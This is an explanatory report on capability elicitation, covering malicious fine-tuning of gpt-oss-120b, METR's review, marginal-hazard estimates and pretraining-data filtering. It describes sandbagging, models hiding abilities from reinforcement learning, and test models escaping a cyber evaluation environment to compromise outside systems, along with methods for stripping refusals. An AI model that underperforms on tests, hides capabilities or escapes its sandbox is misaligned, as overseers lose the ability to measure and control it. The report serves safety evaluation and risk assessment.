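# Fine-tuning AI models to measure dangerous capability, and the hazardous variants this creates

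## What capability elicitation is and why testers modify a model

Capability elicitation is the work testers do to get an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. They may rewrite the prompt, connect the model to tools, give it more computing time or train it further. AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators use elicitation mainly to test for dangerous capabilities, such as skills that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks. A developer who underestimates these capabilities may release the model with too few safeguards. To avoid this mistake, testers often remove the model's existing safeguards before measuring it, and sometimes they add to its skills. The result is an elicited variant, a version or configuration of the model changed for testing, which can be more dangerous than the model released to the public.

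*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after its developer has trained it. Unlocking brings out a skill the model already has, while enhancing supplies part of the skill. Testers cannot tell from a higher score alone how much of each they have done.

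### The model and what surrounds it

A language model is a network of simple processing nodes, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one node affects another. Training adjusts the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of them at one moment in training, so a developer may hold many checkpoints of a single model, some from before any safety training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes pre-training as the stage that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller body of examples, to fit the model to a task or make it more useful in general. It is far cheaper than building a leading system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples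 that a stronger model generated.

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes how the model answers but may leave most of its knowledge intact. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much more open-weight models can do once their refusals are removed, and found that this gap widened with model size in Meta's Llama 3 family. A helpful-only model is one its developer has trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones.

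Other protections sit outside the weights. A classifier is a separate program that reads the user's prompt or the model's answer and flags or blocks it if it looks harmful. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Classifiers, system prompts, refusal training and user monitoring together make up the safeguards. A scaffold is software that also sits outside the weights, but it makes the model more capable by giving it tools, memory and repeated attempts. One of the simplest scaffolds gives the model a calculator. A product therefore includes much more than its model. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

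A developer's ability to limit misuse depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them and lets customers use the model through a website or API, where it can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. A person running their own copy can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals.

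### Default behaviour, good prompting and further training

Suppose a county archive wants to know whether a language model can transcribe handwritten seventeenth-century parish registers. An archivist uploads a page and asks what it says. By default, the model gives a two-line summary and declines to list the names because they are personal data, so it scores near zero when the archivist counts correctly transcribed words.

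A colleague tries again. She tells the model that everyone on the page died three centuries ago, and gives it a list of the abbreviations that parish clerks used and a tool for enlarging parts of the image. She also has it make five attempts and keep the readings that most of them agree on. The score rises to 65 per cent, with no change to the model's weights.

The archive then fine-tunes a copy of the model on 4,000 pages that its own staff transcribed, and the copy scores 90 per cent with the same tool. These figures are invented, but they show how one model can produce three very different scores. More pages or a better training method might raise the score again, to 94 per cent. A capability ceiling is therefore the best performance that a given actor could get from the model with a stated amount of effort. The ceiling may be about 65 per cent for a hobbyist with an ordinary account,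 but it is at least 90 per cent for an institution with the weights, the training data and some money.

Some of those last 25 points may come from reading skill the model already had, and some from new knowledge of how particular clerks formed their letters. Anyone estimating risk can mostly ignore the difference, because an attacker who could do the same training would end up with the same copy. The difference matters more for judging what the testers have made, because a copy with new knowledge can do things that no prompt could have got the original to do.

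Researchers have built artificial cases to compare how well different elicitation methods work. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the capability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt, or writing the opening of the model's answer for it, worked moderately well, and steering the model's internal signals as it ran was ineffective. Because the researchers trained the models to hide the capability, this ranking may not apply when a gap between what a model shows and what it can do arises naturally. *The Elicitation Game* notes numerous cases of such natural gaps, in which people drew latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

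### Why a test of the shipped model gives only a lower bound

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound and treats it as conclusive. It is conclusive about the task, but if the solution was in the training data, the pass may be weak evidence of the wider skill. A failed test does not prove that the model lacks the capability, because a refusal, a poor prompt or a missing tool can produce the same result.

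METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote guidelines for telling these failures apart. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with underlying ability and could be fixed on nearly every task with a small amount of training data, some work on the scaffold or a bug fix. Examples include ethical refusals, a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, and an agent (a model that works through a task by itself) that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. "Real" failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept or being unable to use something read earlier, have no obvious fix. Other failures fall in between because they involve trade-offs, where a fix for one task could worsen performance on another. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

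Under the guidelines, evaluators should either repair each spurious failure and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Counting a refusal as a success is cautious and needs no new model, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model could have done the task. Repairing the refusal and rerunning the task answers that question, but if the repair is fine-tuning, it also creates a model that no longer refuses. METR says that it based its categories of failure on experience and informed guesses, and that it had not tested whether failures really divide up in this way.

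UK AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Its examples include better prompts, tools, scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. On that estimate, a tester who runs a model without these techniques is in effect testing one from an earlier stage of AI progress.

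Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, possibly to avoid restrictions, can add to the shortfall. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. One response is to train the model further, because training rewards it for succeeding. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues that if a dangerous capability fails to surface even after reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), a developer has a stronger case that the model is safe. It also studies how that inference could fail if a model recognises the purpose of the training and hides its ability throughout.

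### Thresholds and the claim to be below one

Developers have tied decisions to these measurements. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025, a document that sets out how the company will manage severe risks from its most advanced models. Most of these frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. As of December 2025, OpenAI's framework had two levels. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI would require safeguards and security controls for it. A model at "Critical" could open unprecedented routes, and OpenAI would halt further development until its protections met a stricter standard. Meta had its own "High" level and would not release a model that reached it. These commitments are largely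 voluntary, and outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies keep them.

A single good result can show that a model is above a threshold, but showing that it is below one is much harder. Let *s* be the score that testers obtained, *C* the highest score that the actor they are worried about could reach (the ceiling), and *T* the threshold, all on the same scale. A genuine score cannot exceed the ceiling, so *s* ≤ *C*. If *s* is at or above *T*, then *C* is too. If *s* is below *T*, *C* could still be on either side of *T*, so testers have to estimate how far *C* lies above *s*. If the archive had required special review for any model able to read 80 per cent of the words, a tester who stopped at 65 per cent would have cleared a model whose ceiling was 90 per cent.

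METR's guidelines call for a moderate effort at elicitation, plus a safety margin for what more effort might achieve. The model counts as below the threshold only if *s* plus the margin is still less than *T*. Evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that they believe the margin is large enough. Much of the judgement lies in setting that margin. Testers who have only prompted the shipped model need a wide one, and if the model is strong, *s* plus a wide margin may reach *T*, so they cannot show that the model is below the threshold. Testers modify a model mainly so that they can defend a narrower margin, which they can do after removing the refusals, building a good scaffold and training the model on the task.

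The right modifications depend on who might misuse the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its developer has reason to do so first, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models before it released their weights in 2025. For a closed-weight model, METR points to theft of the weights and to employees with access. Even if the weights are secure, many users of a popular product will try prompts and tools that the testers never thought of. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying skill. Attackers also differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and computing power, as UK AISI points out, so the same model can be below a threshold for one attacker and above it for another.

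A score after training is better evidence of a model's maximum capability than a score before it, but it is still only a lower bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists some mundane ways training can fall short. Fine-tuning often teaches a model to imitate human demonstrations, and the model might do better with a strategy that no human would use. It might also need more examples than the testers have.

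A model's maximum score on a test also doesn't establish the maximum harm it could cause. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that testers should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome, given the money, materials and expertise the actor already has. In one study it cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Full elicitation would have improved the estimate of what those models could write without showing what a novice could then do in the laboratory.

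### The problem

To claim credibly that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to let testers try hard to push it above. If they fail, the estimate is better and the variant is probably not very dangerous. If they succeed, they have learned that the model can cross the threshold, but they also have a variant with the dangerous skill and fewer safeguards. The effort needed for a credible estimate can therefore create a dangerous model. This problem is most serious with the strongest models, where a wrong estimate would also do the most harm. Harm can also occur during the test. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had got out of their test environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

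Elicitation may leave behind a full set of modified weights, an adapter, the training datasets, transcripts of the model's outputs, and the scaffold testers built to run the model. An adapter is a small file of trained parameters that changes a model's behaviour when added to the original weights.

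## Methods for finding a model's capability ceiling

Methods for raising a model's test score differ in whether they leave behind a modified model. Prompting doesn't change the weights, removing refusals changes them a little, and training in the dangerous subject usually changes them more. Tools and extra computing time don't change the weights either, but testers often use them with a model they have already fine-tuned, because access to a web browser helps little if the model refuses to answer.

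### What each method reveals and leaves behind

A better prompt can bring out a skill that the model had but was not using. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, can reveal some of the capabilities those refusals hide. Prompting may be the only method available to testers who cannot change the model's weights. It produces only text, not a modified model, though a jailbreak that works is easy to copy and share. Prompting is an unreliable way to measure capability because the model may still refuse some questions.

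Further training removes refusals more thoroughly. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines' account of how it tests its open-weight models, cites research showing that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a model's answer, which helps explain why so little training can undo it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra says that her team found it trivial and cheap to strip the safeguards from several open-weight models. The result is a helpful-only model, which testers store as full weights or as an adapter. It has roughly the same knowledge as the original, but whoever holds it does not need a jailbreak.

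Training a model in the dangerous subject can add new ability as well as bring out ability it already has. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what worked examples show, but only on tasks that the testers can score and that the model sometimes gets right. Both methods leave behind a model that may know more than the original, and the data used to train it. Reinforcement learning also leaves practice tasks and scoring programs, which someone could use to train a different model.

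Testing a model with tools and scaffolds shows what it could do if it could look things up, run programs and correct its own mistakes. Web access can also inflate the score by letting the model find test answers online, so testers have to block the sites that carry them. The scaffold is ordinary software that remains after the test, and anyone who has it can later attach it to a stronger model.

Extra computing time can reveal abilities that a model shows only occasionally. With consensus, testers take the most common of several answers. With best-of-*k*, the model produces *k* attempts and a judge picks one. The pass@*k* score counts a task as solved if any of the *k* attempts succeeds. These methods leave little behind except transcripts. How well a pass@*k* score predicts an attacker's success depends on whether the attacker could recognise the successful attempt and withstand the failures.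 Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer could probably do both, but someone with ten different laboratory protocols might not know which one works.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI used most of these methods together before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, named the procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They trained the model as an attacker might, once for biology and once for cyberattack. Developers of other open-weight models had instead estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the threshold and they doubted that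 a little more training would bring it there.

The attacker they imagined was a person or group that understood machine learning, had good software for reinforcement learning, could collect specialist data, and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, which may be within this attacker's budget. Skill and data therefore seem to matter at least as much as money in separating this attacker from a company able to train its own gpt-oss.

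The team first trained the model not to refuse, using a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals of such requests fell to near 0 per cent, and the model kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team reported separate results for a version with only this additional training, so that readers could distinguish the effect of removing refusals from the effect of later steps.

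For the biology version, the team also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and added specialist data. Some of this data came from public sets of biology questions and some from inside OpenAI, including material made with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. In early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of this material.

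#### Biology results

The clearest change came on a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The shipped model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. Testing only the shipped model would have shown no ability on these questions.

The other three main tests covered practical laboratory knowledge and debugging protocols, and the biology version did less well on them. On ProtocolQA, which asks what went wrong in a published protocol, it remained below the expert baseline even after targeted training. It also scored below the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, a new test OpenAI built from procedures that scientists had used themselves and never put online. OpenAI set that threshold at 36.4 per cent, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs.

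Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help to create a known biological threat. On the first four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge and scored lower on the other three. The one-point lead means little because some of the tests have margins of error several points wide. In the model card, which uses a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 leads on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, supplied four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well on these as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

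Most of the biology improvement came from removing refusals and adding browsing. These steps take much less skill than assembling expert data, so the result is more relevant to ordinary attackers than the seven-figure budget suggests. Using extra computing time to have more copies of the model vote on each answer did not improve the score on the practical-knowledge test.

OpenAI used jailbreaks to get past the rival open-weight models' refusals, but did not fine-tune them or give them its own browsing setup, as it had with gpt-oss. This probably made gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was. Even so, on most tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and OpenAI took this as evidence that releasing gpt-oss would not advance the frontier by much.

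#### Cyber results

For the cyber version, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from security competitions in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the model on 264 challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. The model had a web browser and a terminal with standard security tools. To prevent cheating, the team had o3 list sites with solutions and blocked them.

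After the training, the score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The team also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Every model scored 0 per cent on these unless it received hints. The model card, however, reports that no model solved any of the ranges even with hints.

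Training the model not to refuse and letting it browse had both helped in biology, but they made almost no difference on the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time. Many of its failures came from general problems rather than anything specific to security. It misjudged time limits, had trouble with its tools, and gave up too soon on approaches that were working. OpenAI had already trained it at length as a general agent, so training on a few hundred more puzzles was unlikely to fix these problems.

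The team then tried other ways to raise the cyber score. It trained the model to imitate successful solutions by a stronger internal model, and it had gpt-oss propose several next steps at each stage and choose the best one. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points. The team also estimated how far simple repetition could go, using the formula

pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)),

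where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 10 per cent chance each time would solve a task within ten attempts about 65 per cent of the time. If α is 0.5, ten attempts are worth only about three independent ones, and the figure drops to 28 per cent. (These values are invented.) When the team fitted the formula to the real scores, it estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set.

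By this estimate, enough retries would raise the score by much more than the four points. Whether this matters depends on the target. A well-funded group could make hundreds of attempts to find flaws in open-source code, but that many attempts on a live system would be hard to hide.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after this training. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release the model. The ICLR 2026 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* replaced that sentence with a judgement that the net new harm from the release was limited.

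### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before publication. METR read an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from OpenAI's o4-mini model after malicious fine-tuning, then met the researchers. OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve elicitation or testing, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and submitted its public account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR says it removed one reference to the unpublished draft at OpenAI's request and did not change its conclusions.

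METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Some of the advice changed the study. For example, METR asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with inserted errors.

METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. In the model card, OpenAI combines the recommendations of all the reviewers and says that it acted on 11 of 22, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations done and the sixth partly done.

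The unfinished item was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI answered that the decision was holistic. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them. Outsiders who see the scores therefore cannot tell how far they were from the threshold.

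Without a published threshold, readers have to rely on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, which suggests that gpt-oss was below High too. But METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. Also, gpt-oss had been through malicious fine-tuning, while o3 had at most lost its refusals. If OpenAI had underestimated o3's capability, a score just below o3's would be less reassuring.

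### Why the result may still fall short of the ceiling

Wallace and colleagues say they may have missed the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The cyber set had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real-world zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

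The scaffolds were also simple, with little more than a browser or a terminal. Other researchers have improved results with scaffolds that track progress and hand parts of a task to separate agents. Many of the cyber failures involved poor time management and abandoned approaches, so a better scaffold might have prevented some of them. The reviewers recommended that every test use best-of-*N* scaffolds, which select from several attempts. OpenAI declined because it expected limited gains.

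Missing knowledge is harder to assess. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the weight of several other biology datasets, so an attacker might gain something by training the model on that material. To get some idea of how much, the team removed the refusals from o4-mini, which had been trained on the biology data at full weight, and found that it did no better than gpt-oss on biology. This suggests an attacker might gain little, but halving the weight of some datasets is a mild intervention, so the result is weak evidence about models with stricter filtering. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering can effectively remove selected abilities from protein models, but that fine-tuning may restore them. With such a model, testers who only removed the refusals could miss an ability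 that further training would restore.

The ceiling for less skilled attackers may also be rising. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI coding agents made it easier to get past the safeguards of Evo-2, an open biology model, by fine-tuning it. The paper judges that the risk from Evo-2 itself is probably low, because better biology models are already public. But the attacker in the gpt-oss study had to understand machine learning, and a coding agent can now supply some of that knowledge.

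All of these limits assume that the model is not sandbagging. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning on "password-locked" models, which hid an ability much as those in *The Elicitation Game* did, and largely recovered the ability without the password, according to *Exploration Hacking*. In 2026, *Exploration Hacking* reported training models that kept a chosen ability hidden throughout reinforcement learning, although training on good examples quickly brought it back. The experiment shows that models can resist when they are built to, but it doesn't show that any ordinary model attempts this.

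If a model held back in this way, its score would stay flat during training, much as it would if the model lacked the skill. The gpt-oss cyber scores were nearly flat. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to the model being a clumsy agent, which is a more likely explanation than holding back, and their other experiments give it some support. They also trained the model on successful solutions, the kind of training that exposed the deliberately resistant models in 2026, and its scores did not improve. Testers who use only reinforcement learning would not have this check.

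### Worst-case tests of open-weight models in 2026

Some researchers have proposed the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which would require every developer of an advanced open-weight model to fine-tune it adversarially and test the result before release. Developers would also have to consider the many other things people do with a downloaded model, such as merging it with another model, compressing it, or using its answers to train a new one.

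Current practice falls far short of this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, using its own four criteria for evaluations that address the particular risks of open weights. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

Thinking Machines ran a worst-case test before it released Inkling in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters, more than eight times that of gpt-oss-120b. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tests. It found no new uplift (extra help to an attacker) and judged the versions comparable to existing open-weight models.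 The company reported this conclusion in its post but did not include the versions' scores. FAR.AI also tried to draw out dangerous abilities in the same fields, and neither it nor the other outside testers found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines describes training its versions to comply, but not training them further in biology or cyberattack. The gpt-oss results suggest this might matter less than it seems, because specialist training added little to cyber capability, and most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. But those results come from one model, and Inkling may respond differently. The test is better evidence of what Inkling can do without its refusals than of what a well-funded attacker could train it to do.

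Thinking Machines also judged Inkling mainly against other open-weight models, as OpenAI had partly done with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues pointed out a weakness in this method in 2025. Each release in a series could add only a little to what was already available, yet together they could bring open-weight models up to the High threshold. Guerra's team at RAND has since found that the open-weight models it tested have abilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. A developer that compares a new model only with recent releases could miss this gradual increase, so it also needs to measure the model against a fixed threshold.

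## When a modified variant is more dangerous than the original

A variant can be far more dangerous than the shipped model and still give an attacker nothing new. Comparing the two shows how much difference the safeguards make, but testers can only learn whether the variant would help an attacker by comparing it with the best alternative that attacker already has. The modified gpt-oss-120b, for example, answered biology questions that the shipped version refused, but on most tests at least one other open-weight model nearly matched it.

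### Marginal hazard

Comparisons of this kind come from debates over whether to release open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out a six-step framework for making them. An analyst specifies the threat, identifies the risk and the defences that exist without open models, gives evidence of how much risk the release would add, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists closed models and earlier technologies as two possible baselines. Results from the six-step framework don't always support release, as its first users judged the added risk low for one kind of misuse and considerable for another.

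A variant made for testing differs from a release because its makers intend to keep it. An attacker has to steal it, get it from an insider, or find it after someone has published it by mistake. For any one actor, the marginal hazard of a variant is therefore

marginal hazard = P(actor obtains the variant) × [harm possible with the variant − harm possible with the best alternative].

"Harm possible" here means the harm the actor could be expected to do, given its money, skills and materials. An actor with a better alternative would use that instead, so a negative difference counts as zero.

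Testers have to do this calculation separately for each actor, because the people most able to steal a variant often need it least. Suppose an intelligence agency has a 10 per cent chance of stealing a variant that would let it do $5 million more damage a year. An amateur has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting the same variant, but it would let him do $40 million more. The two hazards are $500,000 and $40,000, an average of $270,000. Multiplying the average chance by the average extra damage would give about $1.1 million, roughly four times too much. (These figures are invented, as are those in the table below.)

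### Four cases with invented numbers

Suppose a criminal group wants to break into company networks and could do $10 million of damage a year with its best alternative to the variant. The table gives damage in millions of dollars a year.

| Variant | Damage with the model as shipped | Damage with the variant | Damage with the best alternative | Chance of obtaining the variant | Marginal hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
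| Refusal-stripped copy of an open-weight model | 2 | 10.1 | 10 | 90% | 0.09 |
| Helpful-only copy of an unreleased closed model | 5 (as planned for sale) | 60 | 10 | 2% | 1.00 |
| Open model trained on scarce expert data | 2 | 25 | 10 | 5% | 0.75 |
| Variant weaker than a model already on sale | 1 | 8 | 10 | 50% | 0 |

The stripped copy of the open-weight model allows five times as much damage as the shipped version. But the group could download the original and strip it themselves, or use one of the uncensored copies others have already published, so the testers' copy saves them only a little work. The group will almost certainly get the testers' copy unless it is locked away, but locking it away would reduce the hazard by at most $90,000.

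The helpful-only copy of the closed model has the highest marginal hazard in the table, although the group has only a 2 per cent chance of getting it. Security matters a great deal here, because halving that chance saves $500,000. A thief who can copy the helpful-only weights may also be able to copy the ordinary weights from the same company and cheaply remove their safeguards. For that thief, the ordinary weights are the best alternative, so the helpful-only copy adds almost nothing. The 2 per cent should therefore cover only situations in which the group could get the variant but not the original, such as by stealing a login to a test account that runs the helpful-only model without its usual classifiers.

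The model trained on scarce expert data is hazardous for a different reason. The group can download the original open-weight model, but it can't reproduce the training without the data. If the data were public, the group could make its own copy and the hazard would fall almost to zero.

The last row resembles gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI was already selling. The marginal hazard could still have been above zero, because the comparison measured only what the two models could do. An attacker using o3 through OpenAI's service has to get past refusals and monitoring, and may lose the account, so a somewhat weaker model without those obstacles could be more useful to him. His best alternative to gpt-oss was probably another open-weight model with its refusals removed. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss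 might add slightly to what those models made possible in biology, so the marginal hazard was probably small but not zero.

Marginal hazard also changes over time. If someone released an open-weight model next year that let the group do $55 million of damage, the helpful-only copy's marginal hazard would drop from $1 million to $100,000. But the world would be more dangerous, because the group could now do $55 million of damage without stealing anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls such an unnoticed rise in danger a "boiling frog" problem. It also points out that AI developers choose different baselines, including human performance and their competitors' models. Most mature safety-critical industries instead check whether the risk left after precautions meets set criteria.

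This objection is strongest when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, since each release changes the baseline for the next. It is weaker when testers are deciding whether to make a variant or how closely to guard it. They need to know how much worse things would be if this particular variant got out, which is what marginal hazard measures. They also need to know what the test is worth, which the formula leaves out. The six-step framework similarly doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risks. Many testers don't get as far as this trade-off. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is available elsewhere.

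### Exposing knowledge and adding it

Whether an attacker could make the same variant depends partly on whether the testers only unlocked knowledge already in the model or also added new knowledge.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much removing a model's refusals changes its knowledge rather than just its willingness to answer. They fine-tuned each of five Meta Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. On all but the largest, they also tried refusal ablation, which edits the weights to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing and needs no further training.

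The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless to discuss. It recorded which of the four answers the model rated most likely, so a refusal could not hide the model's knowledge. It measured willingness by asking the model 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and having an automated judge decide whether the model complied.

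Accuracy rose from about 55 per cent in the smallest model to about 85 per cent in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95 per cent.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities". When compliance rises from 5 to 95 per cent, the estimate rises from 0.04 to 0.81 for a model with 85 per cent accuracy, but only to 0.52 for one with 55 per cent accuracy. The gap between the original and the modified version therefore widens with model size mainly because larger models know more to begin with.

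The product is a rough measure because it combines willingness to answer harmful questions with accuracy on harmless ones. It will be too high if models are less accurate on the harmful ones. Multiple-choice scores also exaggerate knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 per cent, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio. The smallest Llama model scored 55 per cent, only nine points higher. The rise in accuracy with model size is better evidence than any single score.

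Removing refusals can also damage a model. After fine-tuning, the Llama models usually scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, though the larger models lost less. Refusal ablation had almost no effect on these scores. A crudely modified copy could therefore refuse less often than the original but be less useful to an attacker.

#### Models that never learned the material

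O'Brien and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which a model would comply but lacks the knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full dataset and others on a version without the documents that a filter had linked to biological threats. The strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, but they scored at about chance on a harder form of WMDP-Bio, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others.

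The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after the main training to disrupt a model's internal processing of harmful topics. This difference suggests a way to tell whether further training unlocked an ability or added it. If the ability returns after training on unrelated material, the model probably already had it.

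Training on relevant biology text was a stronger attack. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such training run on a model of this size costs only about $50 in computing, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model. For many attackers, either requirement could be a bigger obstacle than the price.

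An attacker can also supply missing knowledge without training the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a model probably offers little extra help with dangerous information it can find by searching, because a person could run the same search. This may understate how much a model helps someone who could find a technical paper but not understand it. The point still affects which alternative testers should treat as the best one available without the model. Browsing accounted for part of gpt-oss's improvement in biology, so testers should compare that version with what a person could do with a web browser, perhaps helped by another model, rather than with no internet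 access.

### Biological sequence models and the supply of data

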